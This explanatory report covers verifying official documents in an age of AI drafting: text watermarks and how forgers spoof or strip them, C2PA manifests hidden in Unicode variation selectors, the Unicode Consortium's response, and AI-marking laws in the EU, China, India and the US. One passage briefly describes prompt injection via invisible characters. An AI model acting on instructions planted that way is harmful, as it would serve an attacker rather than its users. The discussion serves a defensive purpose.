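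A robust watermark becomes a security problem if people treat it as a sign that a document is genuine. Suppose a tax office announces that an AI company drafts its letters and that each one carries the company's watermark. A fraudster could take a real letter, replace the account number, and send out a demand that passes the check, because a watermark robust enough to survive a clerk's corrections will also survive this change. Pang and colleagues conclude that robust watermarks are unsuitable as the only proof that content is authentic.

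Meaning-based defences try to make the watermark fail when the message changes. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) shows why they are needed with an example in which an attacker turned praise into harsh criticism, but the share of green words dropped only from 95% to 85%. However, changing one digit of an account number barely alters a letter's general meaning, so these defences would probably miss the edit that matters most in a payment demand.

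Two watermarks in the same text could help, a durable one that survives edits and identifies the source, and a fragile one that breaks easily and reveals tampering. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes such a pair. *DualGuard* (2025) also uses two kinds of mark to detect piggyback spoofing and trace its source. In an office, though, officials change most of the letters they review, and their corrections would break the fragile mark. A broken mark therefore wouldn't distinguish tampering from ordinary editing.

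### Discrediting a genuine notice

Suppose city health staff write a notice telling residents to boil their tap water. Nobody can add a word-choice watermark to that exact text, because the mark consists of the choice of words. A saboteur who wants to plant one has to circulate a reworded version. On an image of the notice, an attacker could plant a mark without changing a letter.

A saboteur can make a watermarked copy of a health office's warning not to drink the water without learning anybody's secret pattern. A mainstream chatbot that rephrases the notice will normally add its own mark, and Anthropic warns that even proofreading by Claude may trigger its detector. The reworded notice gives the same instructions and looks equally official when someone pastes it into a message. If a fact-checker tests it, the detector will correctly report AI involvement. People may then drink the water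 if the saboteur uses this result to convince them that the office never issued a warning.

The office can publish its original and point out the differences, but this takes time, and residents would have to compare the two versions. Most will see only the message and the claim that it failed an AI check. Someone who owes money or has to appear in court could try the same trick to argue that a real demand or summons is fake.

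If the office did use AI to draft the notice, the original may test positive without any rewording, and the saboteur need only publicise the result. Better watermarking cannot prevent this, because the detector is working as intended.

Wider access to detectors could make watermarks easier to remove and to fake. Pang and colleagues showed that when a public detector returns a confidence score, attackers can use it as feedback to raise or lower the score. They found that adding carefully designed random noise to the scores countered spoofing. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Google's detection for Gemini text gave only a yes or no. This gives attackers less feedback, but it also kept outside researchers from measuring how robust the deployed watermark was, so they had to test the open-source version.

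### On paper

A watermark in the wording is usually a weaker mark than a file's metadata or signature, but those are lost when the document is printed, while the watermark survives even retyping. A bank that receives a suspicious letter on paper could scan or retype it and test the text, if it had access to the right detector.

The test requires an accurate copy of the text, because scanning errors remove evidence of the watermark. If the key uses the four preceding tokens and scanning software misreads 2% of tokens at random, about 90% of the evidence remains (0.98⁵). With 10% misread, about 59% remains. Whoever runs the test should also leave out the letterhead, address and page numbers, because they dilute the result. A notice too short or formulaic to test as a file will be no easier to test on paper.

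A text watermark is as easy to misuse in a printed letter as in an electronic one. If a fraudster changes the account number in an AI-drafted tax demand and mails a printed copy, the wording will still carry the watermark of the system that drafted the original.

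## Can a signed record of origin be attached to a letter or form?

Content Credentials, the signed records that cameras and image generators attach to pictures, can also cover letters and forms. Changing one digit of an account number invalidates a digital signature, though it barely affects a text watermark. Content Credentials work in PDFs and web pages as long as nobody changes the file. For plain text, C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, hides the whole record in invisible characters, a method the Unicode Consortium has objected to.

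### Where the record goes

A PDF can contain other files as attachments, and C2PA stores its signed record, called a manifest, as one of these. Software that supports the standard finds the manifest and checks it the same way it checks one in a picture, while the recipient sees an ordinary page.

A web page can carry a manifest in its head, the part that browsers read but do not display. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is a software library that supports two ways of doing this. Encypher describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification. A script element can contain the manifest itself, rewritten in ordinary letters and digits, which makes it about a third longer, or a link element can give the manifest's web address. The link is the preferred method in the library's documentation, and it would let an authority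 keep the manifest on its own server.

Structured text formats, such as XML and Markdown, allow comments that do not appear in the finished document. The manifest or its address goes into such a comment, between the lines "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" and "END C2PA MANIFEST", and anyone who opens the file in a text editor can see it. *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, another software library, lists the right comment style for each file type. This method could matter for public authorities, which exchange many forms and company filings as XML.

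The manifest can also be stored outside the document, in an online repository. C2PA's guidance for developers recommends this for formats that do not support embedding, and gives text and XML as examples. A copy of the letter then contains no trace of the record, so the recipient has to know where to look for it.

Plain text has no attachments, head or comments to hold a signed record of origin. In February 2026, C2PA launched version 2.3 of its standard, which included a method for attaching a record to plain text, and version 2.4 kept that method.

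### Hiding a manifest behind a sentence

The method uses Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors. A selector normally follows a visible character and specifies its form, for example a "not equal" sign with a vertical slash instead of a slanted one. A byte, the basic unit of computer data, also has 256 possible values, so C2PA assigns one selector to each value.

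Suppose a tax office wants to sign the line "Pay 420 euros by 15 March to account 7731" as bare text.

1. Its software makes a manifest that includes a hash of the line, and signs it.
2. The software puts a short header in front of the manifest. The header contains eight bytes that spell "C2PATXT" followed by a zero, then a version number and the manifest's length.
3. It replaces every byte with a selector. Values 0 to 15 become U+FE00 to U+FE0F, and values 16 to 255 become U+E0100 to U+E01EF.
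4. It adds the selectors after the last visible character, with another invisible character, U+FEFF, in front of them.

The letter C, for instance, is byte 67. Subtracting the 16 values in the lower group leaves 51, which is 33 in the base-16 notation that Unicode uses, so C becomes U+E0133. The start of every hidden block looks like this:

| Header byte | Value | Hidden character |
|---|---|---|
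| C | 67 | U+E0133 |
| 2 | 50 | U+E0122 |
| P | 80 | U+E0140 |
| A | 65 | U+E0131 |
| T | 84 | U+E0144 |
| X | 88 | U+E0148 |
| T | 84 | U+E0144 |
| Zero | 0 | U+FE00 |

Checking software looks for this sequence, turns the selectors back into bytes and then treats the result like any other manifest.

Every byte of the manifest adds one hidden character. A manifest has to hold the statements about the document, the signature and the signer's certificate, so even a small one is likely to take several thousand bytes. At 5,000 bytes, the tax office's line would have 41 visible characters and a little over 5,000 hidden ones. Most selectors take four bytes each in UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, so they would add nearly 20,000 bytes. An email can easily carry that, but an SMS cannot. An SMS that contains unusual characters can hold at most 70 characters per part, and most selectors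 count as two, so this message would need more than 100 parts.

The encoding also complicates the signature. The hash has to leave out the hidden block, so the manifest must record the block's length in bytes. But 16 of the selectors take three bytes in UTF-8 instead of four, so the length depends on the manifest's own content, including a signature that the software can calculate only at the end. This is presumably why the specification calls for padding. The library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, which implements this method, has a function for adding it.

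C2PA chose variation selectors because they are invisible on screen but valid Unicode. The text can therefore pass through programs that expect plain text, and the record can travel by copy and paste between systems that have no file to hold it. Hidden characters at the end of a text are also unlikely to interfere with searching or the way letters join. However, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, C2PA reserves the method for cases where no other embedding method is feasible.

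### The Unicode objection

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the character standard, had already considered a related idea in late 2025, when its technical committee briefly reviewed a proposal for two new control characters for declaring AI involvement in plain text. The committee generally agreed with an internal review that such information belongs in markup, the codes that formats like HTML add around text. Unicode had deprecated or abandoned similar earlier attempts, including invisible tags that named a text's language.

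C2PA's scheme needed no new characters, so it never went through this process. Constable and Hadley (2026) brought it to the committee's attention on 13 January 2026 in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They argued that the scheme uses valid characters in a non-conformant way, because its long runs of variation selectors violate the standard's requirements. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ page, *Variation Sequences*, accepts only the combinations of character and selector on its official lists, and compares inventing one to using an unassigned character number for a character of one's own.

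Constable and Hadley also acknowledged weak points in their case. The standard's section on variation selectors did not explicitly mention conformance. The consortium usually argues against invisible control characters on the grounds that they can break searching and text display, but this would probably not have persuaded C2PA, because its design largely avoids those problems.

They suggested that the EU's AI Act might have made the matter urgent, because it requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. People who work on Unicode might take this to mean text in formats such as PDF and HTML, but regulators might expect metadata even in a plain text file. Microsoft, where Constable works, planned to argue that the rule should not cover plain text. The European Commission's code of practice falls between these positions. It accepts a watermark alone in plain text, so an AI company can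 follow it without using hidden characters.

The Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the scheme at length on 21 January. *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) records concerns about fragility, security and conformance, and the point that text with embedded metadata is by nature structured data, not plain text. The committee also considered the wording on conformance in its own standard deficient. It recommended a formal liaison with C2PA, to be handled by Leonard Rosenthol, and asked an editor to clarify which uses of the selectors do not conform.

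In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that a variation sequence be defined as exactly two characters, a suitable base character followed by one selector, and that a selector anywhere else count as misplaced. By that definition, every selector in C2PA's hidden block is misplaced, including the first, which follows U+FEFF, a formatting character that cannot serve as a base.

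Freytag and colleagues wanted software to show misplaced characters as a missing glyph, the symbol (often an empty box) that appears when a font lacks a character. They were concerned about security, because people can use hidden characters to disguise text or to carry out prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions for an AI system in a document that looks harmless to a person. A program that followed this advice would display more than a page of empty boxes after the tax office's signed line.

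The committee adopted a revised version in April, but the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) show that members still disagreed about how strict to be. Davis wanted stronger language on making misplaced selectors visible. Scherer explained that stricter and broader drafts had not won agreement because of many awkward edge cases. Constable pointed out that the discussion had started with an attempt to encode metadata, and regarded the security of invisible characters in general as a separate, more complicated issue.

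The changes were due in Unicode 18.0, which came out in September 2026, as Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters* (2026) reported. The Unicode Consortium's preliminary release notes, *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), list new definitions and requirements for the use of variation selectors. These do not bind C2PA, but they give software makers a good reason to display or remove the characters its method depends on.

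C2PA's opening character, U+FEFF, is also a problem. Unicode has discouraged its use within text since version 3.2 and reserves it for the start of a file, where it shows how the file stores its characters. Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23*, from the previous version of the standard, strongly encourages developers to use a different character for its old purpose within text.

### What happens to the record in an office

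The people who designed or implemented the method claim that a hidden manifest survives copying and pasting. There seem to be no independent tests of how often it survives in ordinary email programs, word processors and messaging apps. The table shows what should happen, given how the formats work.

| Event | Manifest in a PDF | Hidden manifest in bare text |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient copies the whole text into an empty message | Stays behind in the PDF | Comes along, if both programs keep invisible characters |
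| The recipient copies a paragraph from the middle | Stays behind in the PDF | Stays behind, because it is at the end of the text |
| A program removes invisible characters | Unaffected | Lost |
| A clerk corrects a word, using software without C2PA support | Lost, or the check fails | The check fails |
| An applicant fills in a signed blank form | The check fails, unless the software adds a new manifest | The check fails |
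| Someone merges two signed documents | Lost, or the check fails | The check fails |
| Someone prints the document | Lost | Lost |

C2PA designed the hidden characters only for copying, but many things can still go wrong when text is copied. If the recipient pastes a signed notice under the words "Did you get this too?", the text no longer matches the hash unless the checking software can identify where the notice begins. Many editors also replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, which changes the text even though nobody meant to edit it.

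Removing the invisible characters on purpose takes no skill. The function in Encypher's library that reads a hidden manifest also returns a copy of the text without it. Companies that want to protect their AI systems from prompt injection may well delete invisible characters from all incoming text, which would also delete the provenance of genuine notices.

A saboteur can also make the check on a genuine notice fail without visibly changing the notice. Encypher's library reports an error if it finds more than one hidden block, so the saboteur only has to add a second. The same error occurs when someone innocently pastes two signed notices into one message. The library also allows only one manifest per web page, so combining two signed pages causes a similar failure.

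Forms are harder because people are supposed to change them. Suppose a benefits office publishes a signed blank form as a PDF, and an applicant types in her name and income. The file no longer matches the office's hash, and a checker may report the mismatch the same way it reports tampering. If her PDF program supports C2PA, it can add a new manifest that refers to the old one. Checking software can still verify the office's signature on the old manifest, but it normally no longer has the blank form to compare with the old hash. The check therefore depends on the applicant's program having correctly established that the form was intact when she opened it. Ordinary PDF signatures handle this better because an issuer can permit form filling in advance.

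For letters, an office can avoid most of these problems by signing last, after its software has inserted the name, the amount and the deadline. Every letter then needs its own manifest, but the signature covers the details that a fraudster would want to change.

A fraudster who edits the account number in a signed letter from the tax office can still remove the signed record and send the letter without it. The missing record will make the recipient suspicious only if she knows that the tax office signs all its letters and she receives the letter in a form that could carry the signature, which a photograph or a printout could not.

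### Whose name is on the signature

The same manifest format can support very different claims, depending on who owns the key.

| Owner of the key | What a valid signature shows about a tax demand | How a fraudster could get one |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | One of its systems produced the file | Ask the system for a false tax demand |
| Maker of a PDF program | The program saved the file | Use the program |
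| Tax office | The tax office's key signed this exact file | Steal the key, or trick the office into signing |

Only the tax office's signature authenticates the letter. Under C2PA's specification, the software that makes the manifest signs on the signer's behalf with the signer's credential. An authority could therefore buy ordinary document software and still sign in its own name. But it would have to control who can use that software, or someone could use it to sign a fake, as happened when a Nikon camera signed a picture of a flying pug.

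One file can also hold both kinds of record. Suppose a weather service has an AI system draft a storm warning, and the system exports a PDF with the AI company's manifest. A forecaster corrects the wind speed in software that supports C2PA, and the service signs the final version. The file then shows that an AI system was involved and that the weather service issued the warning. If the forecaster's software does not support C2PA, the AI company's record will probably disappear, but the service can still sign the result. A checker that shows "made with AI" in large letters and hides the issuer's name in a menu would mislead people about a genuine warning.

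News publishers have already argued for signing what they issue. Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, describes publishers as constantly fighting misrepresentation and argues that it is easier to prove what is real than to detect what is fake. Quinn heads IPTC, the news industry's standards body, which keeps a list of verified publishers so that checking software can connect a certificate to a newsroom. Tax offices face a similar problem with fake letters sent in their name. They would need a similar list, because a valid signature from "Tax Office Payments Ltd" would not show that a letter came from the tax office.

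Libraries, archives and museums also have a C2PA community of practice, which published a call to action in April 2026, according to workshop material from the Digital Library Federation (DLF, 2026).

When the Unicode standard was new and still controversial, the Unicode Consortium worried that people would distribute altered copies as the real thing, so it protected the PDF with a password to make it harder to edit. In April 2026, at the meeting where it adopted the new rules on variation selectors, the committee also discussed removing the password. The editorial group thought signing the PDFs would be valuable but did not want to make it a condition for removing the password. Unlike the password, a signature would let any reader check that a copy is unaltered, which is what the consortium originally wanted.

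### Support in 2026

Tools for attaching signed records to text are still mostly for programmers. Encypher's library, published in four programming languages, handles web pages, structured text and plain text. It inserts a manifest into the text and reads it back, but does not create or sign the manifest. Developers can do that with C2PA's own tools or Encypher's paid service. Encypher's claims about how well the hidden characters survive need independent testing, because the company helped design the method, publishes the reference software and sells the service.

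Other developers have published separate libraries for plain text, structured text and text fingerprints. Someone who receives a notice that has lost its hidden characters could use a fingerprint to look up a stored manifest, much as people can for pictures.

AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly mark their chatbots' text with watermarks in the wording rather than with hidden manifests. Signed records are more promising for PDFs, because Content Credentials are an obvious way to add the signed metadata that the European Commission's code calls for. However, the signatures will name the AI company, not the issuer of the document, such as the tax office.

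The mainstream word processors, email programs and PDF readers that clerks and recipients use do not yet seem to show C2PA records for text routinely. C2PA's most visible growth is outside such software; TikTok, for example, joined its steering committee in July 2026. A tax office could already sign its PDFs with Content Credentials, but for now most recipients would see no difference between a signed demand and an unsigned forgery.

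## What do governments require to be marked as AI-made?

The European Union requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems produce, and it requires some publishers to add a visible label. Under these rules, an official document written with AI would usually carry a hidden mark from the AI company but no visible label. China's rules also cover text, but India's and California's do not. The United States has no general federal rule.

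### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for anything other than private purposes. Public authorities and agencies can be providers, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A tax office that drafts letters with a commercial chatbot is only a deployer. If it trains an existing system further on old letters and runs it under its own name, it becomes a provider and has to mark what the system writes.

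Providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as AI-made. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The provider's hidden mark does not count as disclosure, because a reader would need a tool to find it.

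These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add marking to systems already on the market. Nobody has to mark older output, but the rules on visible labels apply to a text that an office generated in July and published in September. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU institutions risk up to €750,000, and each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities.

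The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) gives the Commission's guidelines on interpreting Article 50. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content in July, and by 5 November they were available in 23 languages on its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*.

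Under the guidelines, providers do not have to mark spelling corrections, light polishing, format changes or translations. When Claude translates a German tax letter into Turkish, the Commission therefore does not require the watermark in the translation. Summaries do need a mark, and so do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning of a text. A letter also needs one if a clerk wrote part of it and an AI system generated the rest. It is hard to check afterwards whether an AI system polished a text or rewrote it, since a watermark detector can react to both.

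### What the code asks of AI companies

An AI company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in June 2026. According to the Commission, the code adds no duties to those in the Act. The measures in the code depend on the form and length of the text.

If an AI system exports a tax demand as a PDF, the company adds digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and puts a watermark in the wording. If the system writes the same demand as bare text in a chat window, the company adds only the watermark. Passages of fewer than 200 tokens do not need a watermark, so a short payment reminder has signed metadata as a PDF but no mark as bare text. The drafters expect the 200-token limit to fall as methods improve.

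The European Commission's code also requires signatories to make their best efforts to keep metadata in files that users upload. Signatories must use their terms of use or documentation to prohibit the deliberate removal of marks. They also may not promote tools for circumventing marks. These rules should help preserve marks when ordinary users pass a document through several AI systems, but they will do little against a forger, who already breaks a chatbot's terms by asking it for a false tax demand.

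Companies have to test their marks against paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning, but the code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can use internal ones, which the authorities may review. The code does not clearly rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, which is far too high for mass mailings.

Signatories must offer detectors free of charge, although smaller companies may charge heavy users. The general public gets access if it is likely to see the content. Because text watermark detectors can give misleading results, a company may restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, fact-checkers, journalists and researchers. The code's list does not mention banks or the authority named on a suspicious letter, though a company could presumably admit them. The restriction must end once more reliable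 detectors are established.

Even someone with access has to know which company's detector to use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They could build a shared detector, agree on a standard way of sending a query to the right company, or add a publicly readable signpost to the content that shows which detector to try.

None of this warns an unsuspecting reader. The Act requires people to get the information when they first encounter the content, but for hidden marks, the guidelines take this to mean the moment when someone opens a detector to check it.

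### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission's (2026) list. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. About half of those that signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presented the signature as an extension of Google's work on SynthID and C2PA.

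Apple, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. They can comply with the Act in other ways, but under the guidelines, companies outside the code should explain how, for example by comparing their measures with those in the code. The absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba matters for forgery because both publish open-weight models, which a forger can run without any watermarking step.

A few public bodies have signed as well. Barcelona Provincial Council signed both parts, while the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and Harghita County Council in Romania signed only the part for deployers. Their commitments cover labelling the AI content they publish, but do not require them to sign their own letters so that recipients can check them.

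### Four official documents under the EU rules

If a tax office uses a commercial AI system to draft a letter to one taxpayer, the office does not need to add a visible label. The guidelines treat a text as published only if an indeterminate, fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and they give private correspondence for professional purposes as an example of unpublished text. The AI company still has to mark its output. An exemption for some business systems covers only strictly technical output that stays inside the organisation, so it does not apply to a letter mailed to a taxpayer.

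Article 50 does not require the office to preserve the mark. If a clerk pastes the draft into the office's template, the signed metadata is not copied with it. If she then rewrites a quarter of the text, the watermark may be lost too. Neither step breaks the rules on deployers.

Even if a mark survived, it would not tell the taxpayer who sent the letter. According to the European Commission, the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". Under the guidelines, data protection is also a reason for providers not to process information about the creator when marking content. This protects private users, who may not want their names in every file they make.

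The code lets a company add such information at a user's request, preferably in a separate metadata field. But the company's system signs everything it records, so unless the company checks names, a fraudster could type in "Tax Office" and receive a file in which the AI company's valid signature covers the false name.

A notice on the tax office's website is different because anyone can read it and public administration is one of the guidelines' examples of a matter of public interest. If an AI system wrote the notice, the office has to label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

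The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and review the substance of the text, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and neither is having a second AI system check the text. The office must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. If an AI system changes the substance of a notice after an official has approved it, for example to fit a shorter format, the exemption no longer applies.

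If the office needs a label, it can use the EU's free icon, which shows the letters "AI" alone or with the word "generated" or "modified". The icon may go near the headline. In user tests, people found the versions with a word clearer.

Under the guidelines, an AI-generated storm warning needs a label if a meteorological institute posts it on social media without review. An AI-generated safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it and the responsible agency issues it. National law can also authorise the police to publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without review or a label.

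This exemption for human review covers only text. If the weather service illustrates its approved warning with a realistic AI-generated picture of a flooded street, it has to label the picture, no matter who approved it. Readers could then see an "AI" icon beside a warning that an official had checked.

Form labels such as "Date of birth" and "Account number" fall outside the marking duty because the guidelines exclude short sequences such as single words and interface labels. The duty also doesn't cover the program code behind an online form. A page of AI-written instructions for filling in the form is long enough to be covered, and it may also need a visible label if the office publishes it without review.

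A letter demanding money from one person is therefore less likely to have a visible label than a web page, although it is a more obvious target for forgery. This makes sense if the aim is to protect public debate. But the guidelines also list fraud and impersonation among the risks the rules should reduce, and for forged letters the rules rely almost entirely on hidden marks.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has very large platforms mark images, sound and video that resemble real people, objects or events and falsely appear authentic, as one way to reduce risks. The rule applies regardless of how the material was made, so a photograph of a forged letter could fall under it even if the forger used only a word processor. The rule does not cover plain text.

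### China, India and the United States

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put visible labels on text as well as on pictures, sound and video. In a text, the label can go at the beginning, middle or end. Files also need metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms have to look for that metadata and tell readers what they find, and people and organisations that post AI content have to declare it.

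The Chinese measures do not exempt text that an official has reviewed, so an approved AI-written storm warning that a weather bureau posts online would still need a declaration. An AI service may provide output without a visible label at a user's request if its terms make the user responsible for labelling and it keeps records of the request for at least six months. Those records could help investigators trace a forged letter if the forger used a service that keeps them. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing, altering, concealing or forging marks, which would include planting an AI mark on a genuine evacuation notice.

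India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amended rules define synthetic content as artificially created or altered audio and visual material that appears real and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. The definition does not cover text alone. Services that let people make synthetic content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers.

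India's rules exempt documents, presentations and PDF files prepared in good faith from labelling, as long as the result is not a false document or false electronic record. A health office can therefore use AI to lay out a leaflet without labelling it. AI services must also use reasonable technical measures to stop people from using them to make false documents or electronic records, so a service should refuse to generate a forged certificate.

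This is closer to the recipient's question than the EU's approach, because it depends on whether the document is false. But an AI system often cannot determine that, because a tax office clerk and a fraudster can type the same request for a payment demand. A service that refuses both will lose the clerk as a customer. Refusal is more realistic for passports and identity cards, since few people have a legitimate reason to ask a commercial image generator for one.

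California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They have to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detector. The hidden disclosure identifies the company, the system and the time. The law does not cover text, so these companies have to mark a false tax demand generated as an image but not one generated as text.

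US federal law has no general requirement to mark AI output. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for guidance on labelling synthetic content and authenticating the government's own content. The order led to NIST's survey of techniques, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, but does not require AI-made images to be marked. Forging a federal agency's seal is a crime whatever tool the forger uses.

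| Rules | Do they cover text? | Do they cover public bodies? | Who has to mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, except very short text | Yes, as providers and as deployers | Providers add hidden marks; deployers label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text |
| China: labelling measures of 2025 | Yes | Yes, when they post AI content online | AI services and platforms; users must declare what they post |
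| India: amended intermediary rules of 2026 | No, only audio and visual content | Mainly as users who must declare uploads to large platforms | AI services and large social media platforms |
| California: AI Transparency Act | No, only images, video and audio | Not as users of AI | Makers of systems with over a million monthly users |
| US federal law | No general duty | No general duty | Nobody in general |

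### Signed photographs from governments

Some governments have also looked at signing their own publications, starting with pictures. In its defence authorisation act for 2024, the US Congress told the Defense Department to run a pilot to test open provenance standards on the official photographs and videos it releases. In January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on Content Credentials. They encouraged organisations to prepare for the technology, cautioned that it would not solve the problem of trust by itself, and recommended combining the signed metadata with a watermark and a fingerprint.

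If a defence ministry signs every photograph it releases in its own name, a newsroom can check whether a picture of a damaged ship came from the ministry. The American pilot covers photographs and video but not letters, so it would not help someone who receives a forged call-up notice.

### Telling readers that AI drafted a document

Some governments ask their own staff to disclose AI drafting, even where the general rules on marking would not require it. Under California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act of 2024, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits must disclose this and explain how to reach a human employee. In a letter or an email, the disclaimer goes at the beginning. Under Canada's federal guidance, officials should identify content they produced with generative AI. Australian agencies publish a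 general statement about how they use AI, but it does not identify who or what drafted a particular letter.

California requires AI-generated benefits letters to carry a disclaimer that the EU does not require. The disclaimer may help a recipient decide to call the agency when a letter seems wrong. It could also make a genuine letter look suspicious to someone who associates AI with fraud, and a fraudster can copy the disclaimer along with the letterhead.

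When no rule requires marking, or officials ignore one that does, readers have sometimes discovered AI drafting through its mistakes. In 2024, Alaska's education department proposed a draft policy on mobile phones in schools that cited nonexistent studies. The state's education commissioner said she had used generative AI for a first draft. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on welfare compliance that contained nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. After an academic noticed the errors, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

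Such errors suggest that a report did not qualify for the EU's exemption for reviewed text. If it cites a study that does not exist, its reviewers probably did not check the facts, so under the guidelines the authority should have labelled it. But the authority decides for itself whether its review was good enough. Signatories to the code are asked to describe their review procedures but do not have to record each review. A regulator might therefore learn that a review was inadequate only after a reader has found the invented source.

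False quotations have reached court orders too. In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. The judges told Senator Charles Grassley in letters that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both rulings were genuine court documents, issued before the judges' usual checks were complete.

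## How do governments let people check the documents they issue?

Several governments offer ways to check whether an authority really issued a document, and most of these are older than ChatGPT. An authority can seal the file, print a signature on the page, keep a copy that people can look up, or send its messages through a channel that outsiders can't use.

### Sealed files

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which governs electronic signatures and identification, calls an organisation's signature an electronic seal. *Présentation générale du CEV* (2020), a paper by the French banks' standards committee, CFONB, explains that a server makes the seal in the organisation's name, so no clerk has to sign each letter.

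The strongest kind of electronic seal in EU law is the qualified electronic seal. The organisation gets its certificate from a provider that a national supervisor has approved, and a certified device makes the seal. Courts throughout the EU must presume that the data are intact and come from the named organisation, so anyone who disputes the document has to produce evidence. Each member state publishes a list of approved providers, which checking software can use, but the list doesn't protect people from misleading company names.

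The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes federal laws and budgets, has been digitally signing PDFs for almost two decades. It began with a trial release of signed laws in May 2007 and published a signed federal budget in February 2008, according to an archived GPO page. In a policy statement, GPO (2020) accepted an obligation to guarantee the authenticity and integrity of government information.

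In a file signed in September 2025, GPO attests that nobody has altered the document since the office released it (GPO, 2025). GPO does not vouch for anything that happened earlier, such as an agency supplying a wrong figure.

In Adobe's PDF software, a blue ribbon shows that a document's digital signature is valid. Readers can easily confuse the ribbon with the picture of an eagle-style "Seal of Authenticity" on the page. A help page from the U.S. Government Publishing Office (GPO) explains that the picture appears on a printed copy but the ribbon does not. GPO also tells people who want to highlight passages to print the document to a new PDF, and warns that this copy will still display the seal but will no longer have a signature. The seal alone doesn't prove that a document is authentic, so a lawyer who receives the highlighted copy needs the original file to check it.

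An agency can send its PDFs to the U.S. Government Publishing Office (GPO) over a secure connection and get them back signed, so it doesn't need to run its own signing system. GPO's *Digital Content Solutions* presents this as a way to cut the agency's costs.

### A signature on paper

In 2010 the French interior ministry's document fraud office wanted to protect the utility bills and tax notices that people hand over when they apply for a passport or a benefit. The resulting system, 2D-Doc, puts a square barcode on the document that holds its main details and the issuer's electronic signature for those details. These include the household's reference income on a tax notice and the net salary on a payslip, according to the ministry's reply to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale's *Sécurisation des données personnelles* (2023). Anyone can scan the barcode with a free phone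 app.

The ministry describes the 2D-Doc barcode as resistant to printing and photocopying. Unlike a PDF signature, the barcode's signature covers only a short string of characters. Photocopying alters the image of the page, but a phone that can still read the barcode recovers exactly the characters the issuer signed.

Suppose Claire Martin's tax notice gives a reference income of 18,450 euros for 2025. She may have a reason to change this figure, because French authorities use it to decide who qualifies for several kinds of aid (The Connexion, *French tax notices will arrive soon*). The real barcode contains more fields, but the year and the income are enough to show how it works.

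1. The tax office's software writes a header. It contains the format version, codes for the certificate and the authority that issued it, the dates of issue and signature, and the type of document. A date takes four characters. For example, 123F is the number 4,671 in base 16, and 4,671 days after 1 January 2000 is 15 October 2012.
2. The software adds the fields. Each begins with a two-character code that tells the reader what follows. In a sample proof of address in Scandit's *French 2D-Doc*, documentation from a company that makes scanning software, code 25 introduces the town, Metz.
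3. It signs the header and fields together. In a toy version that covers only the year and the income, the digits of 2025 and 18450 add up to 27, which serves as the hash. With the toy private key, 7, the signature is the remainder when 27 to the seventh power is divided by 33, which is 3.
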